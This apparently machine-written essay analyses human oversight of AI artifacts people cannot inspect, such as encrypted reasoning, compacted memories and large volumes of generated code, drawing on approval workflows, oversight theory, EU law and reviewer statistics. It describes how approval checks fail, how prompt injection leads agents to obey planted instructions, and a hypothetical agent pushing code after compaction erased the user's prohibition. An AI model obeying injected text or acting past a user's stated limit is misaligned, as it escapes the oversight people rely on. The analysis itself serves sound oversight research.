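# Human oversight when people approve or pass on AI artifacts they cannot inspect

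## Background: the artifacts, the approval step and the two human roles

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and can stop or redirect it. In daily software work, this usually means that a program pauses, shows someone a command or a file, and waits for them to approve or reject it. This check depends on the person being able to tell a good command or file from a bad one by looking at it, and often they can't. People now approve, store and forward blocks of encrypted reasoning, lists of numbers taken from inside a model, summaries used in place of much longer conversations, and more code than anyone on the team has time to read.

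In this setting, an artifact is anything an AI system produces that a person approves, stores or hands to another system, such as a command, a file, a message or a block of saved state. An artifact is uninspectable if the person handling it cannot find out what it contains or does by looking at it with the time and tools they have. The definition is deliberately relative to the person, since the same file can be uninspectable for one person and easy for another to read.

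### Models, agents and tool calls

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters for Claude, the company's family of models, and UVA RC's *Terminology*, from the University of Virginia, equates 100 tokens with roughly 75 words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Text outside the window does not affect the next answer unless software puts it back in.

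A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can also take actions. To act, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a command to run or a file to open. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, illustrates the loop with a user who asks for a fix to the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. On the first turn, the model issues a call to run the tests, the software runs them, and three fail. On the second, the model issues calls to read two files. On the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains only text, which ends the loop. The user typed one sentence, and a similar request for a bigger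 job can lead to dozens of calls. In the Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say the important difference between agents and earlier generative models is that agents can act, with direct effects on the systems they connect to.

Customers end up holding so much material they can't read because many model services are stateless, meaning that the server keeps nothing of a conversation between requests. Any of the provider's machines can then answer any request, but the customer has to store the conversation, and the customer's software sends the full history with every request.

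Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* says that developers should add each of Claude's responses to the conversation history unchanged and send the history back with the next question. Developers can also write earlier "Claude" messages themselves, so they can read or make up the ordinary text in a history. But a history can also include "thinking" blocks, which are not ordinary text. In one example, a user asks for the Latin for "ant" from three options. The response starts with a thinking block, which has an empty text field and a string of characters labelled as a signature, followed by a block with the answer, "C". The response uses 32 output tokens for a one-letter answer because the thinking counts as output. The developer can ask for a summary of the thinking, and must return thinking blocks unchanged during tool use. Anthropic is testing an alternative in which the server keeps the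 conversation, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request.

### How an approval step works

An approval step is a point at which software pauses an agent until a person accepts or rejects a proposed action. LangChain, which makes frameworks for building agents, offers a ready-made one, and LangChain describes the order of events in enough detail to follow it through:

1. The model writes a response that contains a tool call, for instance a command that would change a database.
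2. Before anything runs, the software compares the call with a policy that the developer wrote. Some tools run freely and others need a person.
3. If this one needs a person, the software halts the run and saves its state.
4. The person sees the tool's name and inputs and picks one of the decisions that the policy allows. There are up to four: approve the call, edit it, reject it with feedback, or respond, which is meant for tools whose whole job is to ask the user a question.
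5. The software loads the saved state and carries on. An approved or edited call runs. After a rejection, the model receives a message in place of a result and continues from there.

The wait at step three has no time limit, which is convenient but means that circumstances may have changed by the time a person approves the action. LangChain advises developers to look up prices, stock levels and policies again after a long pause, and to confirm that permission still holds. On resuming, LangGraph, the underlying framework, restarts the whole step instead of continuing from the line where it stopped. Any code before the pause therefore runs again, and one approval can create duplicate records if the developer is careless.

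A reviewer's rejection can also fail because of code she normally doesn't see. Developers may set a condition that decides which calls need review, such as only payments above some amount. The software checks this condition before pausing for review and again when it resumes. LangChain warns that if the second check finds that no review is needed, the tool runs and the framework ignores the reviewer's answer, "even a reject".

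### Confirming an action and taking back control

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, built two kinds of approval into Bedrock Agents, its service for assembling agents from models and company software. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* uses the example of a human-resources assistant that books time off. The assistant looks up a leave balance without asking for approval. Booking, changing or cancelling leave alters a database, so those actions are candidates for approval.

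The simpler kind is user confirmation. The employee sees the proposed request and presses Confirm or Reject. If the employee confirms, the agent proceeds with the values on the screen. One purpose is to catch slips. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* gives another, which is to protect against prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. AWS says an agent that encounters such an instruction will comply with it. Confirmation gives the employee a chance to reject the resulting request before the agent carries it out.

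With return of control, the agent prepares the action and hands it to the customer's application, which executes it. The employee gets a form with the number of days off and the start date, and can correct a request that begins on a Sunday by mistake. This gives the employee more say than a yes or no, but the company's own system then has to check the edited request. If the agent has compared a request for three days with a balance of five and the employee then changes the three to 100, the agent's check no longer applies and the company's system has to refuse the request.

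The name "return of control" is misleading, because control returns to the developer's software, which may or may not involve a person. In the example from AWS's *Return control to the agent developer by sending elicited information*, an agent needs the weather in Seattle. It sends the city and date to the application, which fetches the forecast and returns it under the same identifying number without anyone reviewing it.

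AWS closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026 and renamed it Bedrock Agents Classic, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. In its successor, AgentCore, developers reproduce the effect of return of control by defining a tool that runs in their own code. AWS's example is a tool named "approve_purchase", which takes an item and an amount. Human approval is then one more tool the agent can call, so unless the developer also puts a barrier in front of the purchase itself, the request reaches a person only if the model calls that tool.

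### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code has no single approval step. Its user chooses among six permission modes, which Anthropic describes as different tradeoffs between convenience and oversight.

| Mode | What runs without a question to the user | What still goes to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, read-only commands | Most file edits, shell commands and network access |
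| Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file operations inside the project folder | Most other commands |
| Plan | Research for a plan | The finished plan, before any edit |
| Auto | Reading, project edits, and whatever a second model lets through | Chiefly actions that the user's own rules reserve for her |
| Don't ask | Reading and actions she approved in advance; the software refuses the rest | Nothing |
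| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few exceptions, such as deleting critical folders |

Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode unless the user or her organisation has set another mode. In auto mode, a second model reviews the riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this model as "a substitute for a human approver". If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, the program goes back to asking the user for approval. For a new user who keeps the default settings, human approval is therefore the exception, and she has to switch modes to make it routine.

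Anthropic's sample approval prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command "npm test", and four possible answers: no, yes, yes to this and every later command beginning with "npm test", and yes with a switch to auto mode for the session. Two of the three ways to agree therefore approve things that are not on the screen and may not exist yet. Plan approval is similar, because the user agrees to a prose description and one of the options lets the edits that follow go ahead in auto mode.

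### Four artifacts and why each resists inspection

A command like "npm test" is at least short and in plain view. Four other kinds of artifact are harder.

- Encrypted state is a block of a model's hidden reasoning or memory that the customer stores and returns but only the provider can read. The obstacle is secrecy: there may be perfectly ordinary sentences inside, and the customer has no key.
- Latent vectors are lists of numbers from inside a model that represent information without words, and one model can pass them straight to another (one form is the KV cache, the numbers that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, stores for each token it has processed). Nobody needs to hide them, because the representation isn't a human one and looking at the numbers tells a person next to nothing.
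- Compressed memories are what remains after compaction, the replacement of a long conversation history with something much shorter so that an agent can continue. They resist inspection by omission, since a reader can check every sentence of a summary and still not learn what it left out.
- Machine-generated code is the most familiar of the four, and a competent programmer can read any line of it. The obstacle is volume.

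The artifacts here are unreadable in different ways. No person can read a latent vector by looking at it, however long they have. Someone at the provider can read encrypted state. The code and the summary are unreadable only to this person in the time available. A second reviewer or a free week would help with the code but not with the vector, and someone who still had the original conversation could compare it with the summary and find the gaps. People can easily slip from saying they didn't have time to read something to saying nobody could have read it, which is a stronger excuse.

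### The approver and the carrier

People handle these artifacts in two roles. An approver is asked to say yes or no, and her answer decides whether an artifact takes effect. A carrier stores, forwards or publishes an artifact without being asked to judge it, so she is given no moment at which to refuse. She often doesn't know that she is carrying anything, because her software does it for her. One person can hold both roles at the same time. While the reviewer in LangChain's procedure considers a single database command, her company's storage holds the whole saved state of the run, which nobody has asked her about.

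An imaginary but ordinary afternoon with Claude Code shows how the roles fall out. A developer needs to repair the login system of a web application. She begins in plan mode and adds an instruction of her own: don't push anything until I have looked at it. (To push is to send finished changes to the shared copy of the code.) Between one o'clock and half past five she approves the following:

- The plan, a page of prose, which she reads properly. She chooses the option that lets her approve each edit by hand.
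- Eleven edits, one at a time. The first few get her full attention.
- The command "npm test", with the answer that stops the program from asking again. The permission covers a form of words. What the command does depends on the test files at that moment, including tests that the agent wrote a minute earlier.
- One more shell command, with the answer that also switches the session to auto mode. From now on edits inside the project go through without a question, and the second model rules on most shell commands.

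Meanwhile her software carries a good deal that it never asks her about. Anthropic documents most of it:

- Notes that Claude saved in earlier sessions. The program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them, whichever comes first, when she starts work.
- The conversation itself, which goes back to the provider with each request, along with any thinking blocks that have to accompany it.
- A plain-text record on her own disk of every message, tool call and result. She could open it. She doesn't.
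- The report of a subagent, a helper that the main agent started for a side task. The helper's tool calls stay out of the main conversation, and only a summary comes back.
- A summary of her own session. At about four o'clock the context window fills up and the program compacts the conversation, a process in which detailed instructions from early on may disappear.

This list includes all the artifacts except latent vectors, which belong to systems where models exchange internal numbers directly. The summary can affect what the reviewing model blocks. That model treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation before each decision. Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message containing the instruction, and recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anyone who needs a guarantee. The developer set no such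 rule. If compaction at four o'clock removed her instruction, the agent can push its work at ten past five without asking, because auto mode allows pushes to the project's own repository by default.

The agent can also open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes into the main code. By default, the reviewing model blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so this one needs her approval. It changes several thousand lines, most of them written after she stopped approving edits one by one. She has twenty minutes before she leaves, and she starts with the description at the top, which the agent wrote.

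## What makes oversight meaningful

The developer who has twenty minutes to review a long pull request can at least read part of it. A case where reading is impossible shows more clearly what oversight requires.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers overnight. In the morning, the software pauses before sending back to the provider a block of encrypted state that the agent needs to resume its work. An employee sees the size of the block, the name of the job and two buttons, Continue and Discard. If she presses Discard, the software deletes the only copy and the job ends. She is conscientious and in no hurry, but she can't read the block's contents.

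A person who approves an AI artifact she cannot inspect can still stop it, which someone who only passes it on cannot do. Whether that makes her an overseer depends on which account of oversight one accepts.

### Four conditions on the overseer

One influential definition comes from a group of computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

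- Causal power, the power to "establish a sufficient causal connection" to the part of the world that matters, here the risk.
- Epistemic access, meaning "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".
- Self-control, meaning that she can decide on any course of action open to her and then carry it out.
- Fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

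The word "sufficient" is deliberately vague because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different powers and different knowledge. Effectiveness also comes in degrees, and calling someone effective means she is effective enough for her setting. The first three conditions are also the group's definition of moral responsibility, hence their slogan "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". On this view, if the employee lacks the knowledge, she is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for reducing the risk.

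She has the causal power the definition requires. The definition excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. LangChain warns about another, a framework that ignores a reviewer's rejection. Discard is a real option because it ends the job. She can't use it to remove one bad instruction and keep the rest, but Sterz and colleagues count even unattractive options as real, such as halting a whole production line for no reason.

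The employee can also start the day with self-control and fitting intentions, but they may not last. Oversight fails if a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and a hundred blocks that look alike give her nothing to focus on. Sterz and colleagues also point out that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a bad output stand if they think they would have no good explanation. The employee can never draw a good explanation for pressing Discard from the block. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study that builds on the four conditions, recommends motivating and satisfying work to encourage fitting intentions. That seems hard to provide for someone whose whole task is pressing one of two buttons.

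The remaining condition is epistemic access, which means that an overseer should know roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. The employee knows what Discard does, but she has no access to the block's content and no idea whether it contains a plan to pay a forged invoice. The definition allows her to be ignorant of parts of her situation, including the content, as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives. She could therefore meet the condition if she could learn from something other than the block on which mornings to press Discard, but the case as described includes no such source.

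Suppose that ten blocks in every thousand would lead to a bad payment. If she discards one block in five at random, on average she stops two of the bad ones and 198 of the good ones. Eight bad blocks remain among the 800 she lets through, so the share of bad blocks is still one per cent. Now suppose she gets an outside warning that goes off for eight of the ten bad blocks and fifty of the good ones. She discards those 58, and two bad blocks remain among 942, or about 0.2 per cent. She can discard blocks in both cases, but the average payment run becomes safer only when she has the warning.

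The button does have one use that doesn't require her to know what the block contains. If the bank calls to report a strange payment, she can discard the block within minutes, and the agent can't resume. This is useful, but only after someone has noticed a problem elsewhere.

Power and knowledge also seem to be linked in how people see their own part in an accident. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. The employee has the choice without the knowledge, so we can't infer from this result how she would feel. But the paper's advice is relevant to her. Where the aim is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, it recommends that designers secure both the overseer's understanding and her ability to change what happens.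 Where the aim is only better performance, gaps in either may matter less.

### Tracking and tracing

An older account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), puts much less weight on the operator. It discusses weapons that select their own targets. Diplomats and campaigners had agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but not on what the phrase meant. Having a person present could not be enough, since a soldier who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on controls very little.

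They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. They extend this idea from one person's mind to a system of people and machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires that the system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the relevant facts. They make this precise with a device from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be some fact that matters, for instance that an invoice is forged, and let M be the method someone uses to find out. M tracks P if both of these hold:

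1. If P were false, M would not indicate P.
2. If P were true, M would indicate P.

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record is not enough to establish them. The paper gives the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its photographs by tracking snow, which was in most of the wolf pictures, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The paper accepts that no real system will be perfect and that people have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

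The payment agent meets the tracking condition if it would pay a genuine invoice and withhold payment for a forged one, and if its behaviour would change when the company's reasons changed, for example because the directors had decided to drop a supplier. Somebody could test this without reading the block, by planting forged invoices and watching what the agent does. The employee hasn't done this and can't do it from her screen, so she depends entirely on others to find out whether the agent meets the condition.

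Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use who is in a position to understand two things: what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The employee probably meets the accountability requirement but not the one about understanding the system. An engineer at the provider might meet only the latter, being familiar with the model and able to decrypt the block but convinced that payments are the customer's responsibility.

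Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure in the military. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its use. Neither group includes such a person, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

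The two accounts therefore disagree about who has to understand the system. Sterz and colleagues say the overseer must, because they are asking whether she can do her job well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are asking whether anyone controls the system, so for them it can be a designer who understands it. Both could be right about the payment agent. If an engineer at the company had tested it thoroughly and accepted responsibility for it, the agent might be under meaningful human control even though the employee at the button contributed nothing. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a later discussion of the framework, similarly argues that involving a person guarantees little, particularly when systems run at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

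### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act has its own oversight requirement, Article 14, which does not apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but lawmakers postponed this part in July 2026. They cited late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the bodies that assess compliance. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI systems in a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that count as high-risk because of EU product legislation. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

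The article covers only high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the areas covered. An agent that pays suppliers probably wouldn't be covered, so suppose the employee's company also has an agent that screens job applicants, and the sealed block contains its working notes on them.

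The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The employee's position on each follows.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How the employee stands |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Documentation can tell her the limits. She can notice only those anomalies that show outside the block. |
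| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | She can be fully aware of it and still have nothing to check. |
| Interpret the output correctly | This depends on whether the block counts as output. |
| Decide not to use the output, or disregard, override or reverse it | She can refuse to use it. To reverse anything, she would have to know what the agent has already done. |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can stop it. The state may not be safe if half the applicants have already had their rejections. |

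The row about output is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as output. If the output is the final ranking of applicants, she can read it, and the article may not cover the block. If the output includes everything the model passes on, she does not meet the requirement, because she cannot read the block. The block is also an input to the agent's next step, and Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for omitting inputs, which an overseer may need to understand just as much. They also call the list a loose collection of items, some as concrete as a stop button and others very abstract.

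For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. That rule makes sense for photographs because two people can look at them independently, but adding a second person doesn't help when neither can read the block they are checking.

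Whether this kind of oversight counts as compliant will depend largely on how regulators test it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. The employee would do well on a checklist because she is a named person with training and a stop button. But if an experimenter mixed bad blocks in with good ones, the employee would discard both at the same rate.

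The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, addresses the same issue by giving people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company could try to avoid this rule by having someone click on each decision, but regulators have tried to prevent that. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes their guidance. The group of European data protection authorities then known as the Article 29 Working Party wanted oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Britain's Information Commissioner's Office wrote that a decision doesn't escape the rule "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it". Both expect the reviewer to have the competence and authority to overrule the system and to weigh all the relevant information.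 The employee has the authority but can't weigh the information, because it is in the block they cannot inspect.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard on 4 April 2023, in three linked judgments about drivers for Uber and Ola Cabs. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud without hearing them. It argued that the decisions were not solely automated, because members of a risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software raised a signal. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures of drivers whom the team had spoken to before deciding on a permanent ban. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, as Turner (2023) explains, and the appeal judges overturned the lower court on the point. (The last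 paragraph of WageIndicator's summary gives the opposite outcome, but Turner and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* agree that the court rejected Uber's defence.)

As far as these accounts show, the risk team could read the material it reviewed. Uber still lost because it couldn't show that the review had any substance, so being able to read a file does not make the review meaningful. The company with the sealed block would be in a weaker position, because it could produce a log of every time the employee pressed Continue but no record of why. It could not simply plead confidentiality either, since Eurofound notes that the court rejected trade secrets as a reason for withholding information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions.

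### Green's case against oversight rules

Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm even when everyone follows them. He surveyed 41 policies on the human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen insist that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines the word precisely, but he finds three requirements in them: the reviewer can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers the other evidence without relying on the algorithm. He cites a large body of research to argue that people rarely do this or rarely improve decisions by doing it. A later section covers the evidence on people who approve AI actions.

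He also argues that when lawmakers rely on oversight that doesn't work, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. People have good reasons to distrust an algorithm, and an agency calms them by promising that a human will check every decision. If the human can't catch the errors, the faulty algorithm has faced less scrutiny than it would have without the promise. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the person who did the checking.

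Green's best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested in the next two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but it allowed judges to consult the scores when sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so a score that is not allowed to change any is useless. He also argues that if the court would not have allowed COMPAS without human oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with oversight.

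That last step also applies to the sealed block. The company can truthfully tell its auditors that a person approves every block before the agent continues. But if its directors would refuse to run the agent without her, they are relying on protection she doesn't provide.

A high rejection rate wouldn't make the oversight meaningful. Some of the regulators' guidance treats a reviewer's almost constant agreement with the system as a sign that the decisions are really automated. Green replies that overrides are often mistaken, so their number is poor evidence of their quality. For example, the employee could appear independent just by discarding every tenth block.

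Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency justify in writing why it is suitable, provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, and wait for public review and approval. He doesn't want governments to drop human oversight and trust the algorithms, or to ban algorithms in general. Sterz and colleagues, who discuss his work, warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has clearly defined it, and they point to studies in which human operators did catch a system's errors. The two positions are fairly compatible. The four conditions describe what the employee would need, and Green's proposal requires whoever gave her the button to show that they are met. His evidence comes mostly from people who could see a prediction and the facts of the case, while she can see much less.

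### The argument from understanding

Many people's first reaction to the sealed block is that nobody can oversee what they can't understand. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A person oversees an artifact only if she understands it.
2. The employee does not understand the sealed block.
3. Therefore, the employee does not oversee the sealed block.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The first premise has serious support. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, write that having a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person "can independently see into the loop". The purpose of oversight also supports the premise. Oversight is supposed to reduce risk, and an approver reduces the risk per artifact only if she stops bad artifacts more often than good ones. To do that, she needs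 to be able to tell them apart, and understanding the artifact is what lets her do so.

Understanding an AI artifact is only one way to tell whether it should be approved. A customs officer, for example, can pick out a suspicious container by its weight and route without opening it.

The difficulty is that "understands" is ambiguous. If it means knowing what the artifact contains, premise 2 is certainly true, but premise 1 is too strong because it implies that the customs officer isn't overseeing anything. If it means knowing enough about the risk to decide well, which is close to how Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access, premise 1 is hard to deny, but premise 2 becomes a factual claim about what evidence the employee has. In the original case she has none, so the conclusion holds for her, though it may not hold for everyone who handles a sealed block.

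### The objection from expertise

The main objection to the argument is that people routinely oversee experts without understanding their work. A hospital director with no surgical training can suspend a surgeon. Company boards oversee accountants, and clients oversee engineers whose calculations they couldn't follow. They rely on evidence about the expert, such as qualifications, results, complaints and other experts' opinions. If that counts as oversight, being unable to read a sealed block doesn't by itself rule oversight out.

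This is a good objection to the first reading of premise 1. It helps the employee only if she has something comparable to what the hospital director has, which requires meeting several conditions.

The evidence has to depend on the quality the approver cares about. A surgeon's low complication rate is evidence of skill if a worse surgeon would have had a higher one, but it is much weaker evidence if the surgeon takes only easy cases. Similarly, six months of correct payments count in an AI agent's favour only if a faulty or hijacked agent would have done worse. An agent that went wrong only on one rare type of invoice could have the same record.

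Meaningful oversight also requires someone who can understand the work. The hospital director can't interpret a scan, but she can ask another surgeon who can. People at the provider can understand encrypted state. There may be nobody who can interpret a latent vector, in which case the evidence has to come from how the models behave.

The evidence should not all come from the party under review. Boards hire outside auditors because an accountant's word about his own books isn't enough. The provider of the sealed block built the model, holds the key and writes the assurances, so the word "independently" in Mitchell and colleagues' condition matters. The auditors may be a problem too. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, so human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

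Evidence about a provider and its model supports a judgement about the blocks in general, and it goes out of date when the provider changes the model. The employee can't use it to decide whether to discard a particular block unless somebody has also checked that block. Where the objection succeeds, it mostly shows that someone can oversee the process that produces the blocks, as a hospital director oversees a surgeon without directing each incision. That person is more likely to be the manager who chose the provider and set the agent's spending limit than the employee who approves the blocks one at a time.

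Finally, someone has to receive the evidence while they can still act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss an airline pilot whose collision-avoidance system takes over in a split-second emergency. He can't evaluate the system then, and he relies on engineers, mechanics and inspectors whose work he never sees. His duty is to check before he flies whether the system will let him do what he ought to do, or to have someone inspect it on his behalf. The designers have a matching duty not to make that inquiry impossible or unduly difficult. For the sealed block, the equivalent time is before the agent's first night of work, when the company can still ask the provider what anyone outside will be able to check, and can decline to use the agent if outsiders won't be able to check anything.

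## Rubber-stamping and how to measure it

If the company uses the payment agent anyway, it needs to know whether the employee's approval makes a payment run any safer. Rubber-stamping here means approving in a way that hardly depends on whether the artifact is good or bad. People usually use the term to criticize someone's effort, but by this definition even a conscientious person rubber-stamps when she can't tell the difference.

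### What an approval is worth

Two numbers describe a reviewer. Her detection rate, d, is the share of harmful artifacts that she rejects, and her false-rejection rate, f, is the share of harmless artifacts that she rejects. Suppose that a share p of the artifacts reaching her are harmful. Before she decides, the odds that any one of them is harmful are p to (1 − p). She lets through a fraction (1 − d) of the harmful ones and (1 − f) of the harmless ones, so for the artifacts she approves:

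odds of harm after approval = p/(1 − p) × (1 − d)/(1 − f)

The last fraction, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio, is the factor by which her approval changes the odds that an artifact is harmful. It is 0 if she approves nothing harmful and 1 if her approval leaves the odds unchanged. It exceeds 1 if she rejects harmless artifacts more often than harmful ones.

When the employee discarded one block in five at random, d and f were both 0.2 and the factor was 1. With the outside warning, d was 0.8 and f was 50/990, or about 0.05. The factor was therefore about 0.21, so the share of bad blocks fell from one per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

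You can learn little about either number from a high approval rate. Suppose three commands in every hundred are harmful. One reviewer rejects exactly those three, and another rejects three at random. Both approve 97 per cent, but the factor is 0 for the first reviewer and 1 for the second. The approval rate limits d when harmful commands are more common than rejections. If ten commands in every hundred were harmful, a reviewer who rejected only three commands could catch at most 30 per cent of the harmful ones. In ordinary work, harmful commands are presumably much rarer than that, so the limit doesn't help.

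If an employee cannot inspect a block and has only its size and job name to go on, and these look the same for good and bad blocks, then any rule she follows will reject both at the same rate. Whether she approves everything, tosses a coin or discards every block with an odd number of bytes, d equals f and her approval carries no information about whether the block is good.

### One dangerous command per session

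Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people approve a dangerous command when they can read it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour mattered. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

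The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and let through only 6 that a tester had rejected. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer let it through | Total |
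|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison points out that the automated reviewer would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. The testers rejected only 6 of those 116 commands (middle column), so using both reviewers would have raised the total caught only from 937 to 943. The testers would have rejected about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the automated reviewer's, so the commands that the software missed seem to have been harder for people too.

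Detection also fell as sessions went on. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of early dangerous commands, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Some of the drop could come from differences between testers who had short sessions and those who had long ones, although fatigue is the obvious explanation.

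The 13.6 per cent figure may not hold for developers in general. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and someone who could lose her company's database might read more carefully. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

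The value of an approval depends on the false-rejection rate as well as the detection rate, and Anthropic's article doesn't give a false-rejection rate for the testers. In real use, Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless, so an illustrative false-rejection rate (f) is about 0.03. With a detection rate (d) of 0.136, approval multiplies the share of harmful commands by about 0.864/0.97, or 0.89. If one command in a thousand were harmful before review, about 0.89 in a thousand would be harmful after approval. With the 5 per cent detection rate from late in a session, the factor is about 0.98. The detection and false-rejection rates come from different people doing different work, so neither result is a measurement. If the testers had also rejected 13.6 per cent of harmless commands, approved commands would have been just as likely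 to be harmful as commands before review.

### What users approve and what they send back

Anthropic reports that the same product's users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single prompts. It takes the low rejection rate for single prompts as a sign that many users click by reflex, and the higher rate for plans as a sign that they scrutinise other kinds of request more closely.

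That may well be true, but the two percentages can't establish it. A plan can be unsatisfactory without being dangerous, so far more than 3 per cent of plans may deserve rejection. Rejecting a plan is also a normal part of drafting, since the user says what to change and gets a new version, whereas rejecting the command "npm test" mostly gets in the way. Plans are in prose, arrive before any work has been done, and concern what the user knows most about, which is what she wants. People who choose to work from plans may also be more careful already. Someone would have to plant defects in both plans and commands to find out how much of the gap is due to attention.

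Reading a plan closely protects users only to the extent that the agent follows it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would then do. Developers who trust a plan this way may stop reading the agent's commands because they took care over the plan.

Many users have also switched off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that permits some shell commands. For 5 per cent of users the rule allowed any shell command, and for another 43 per cent it allowed anything run through a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still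 see.

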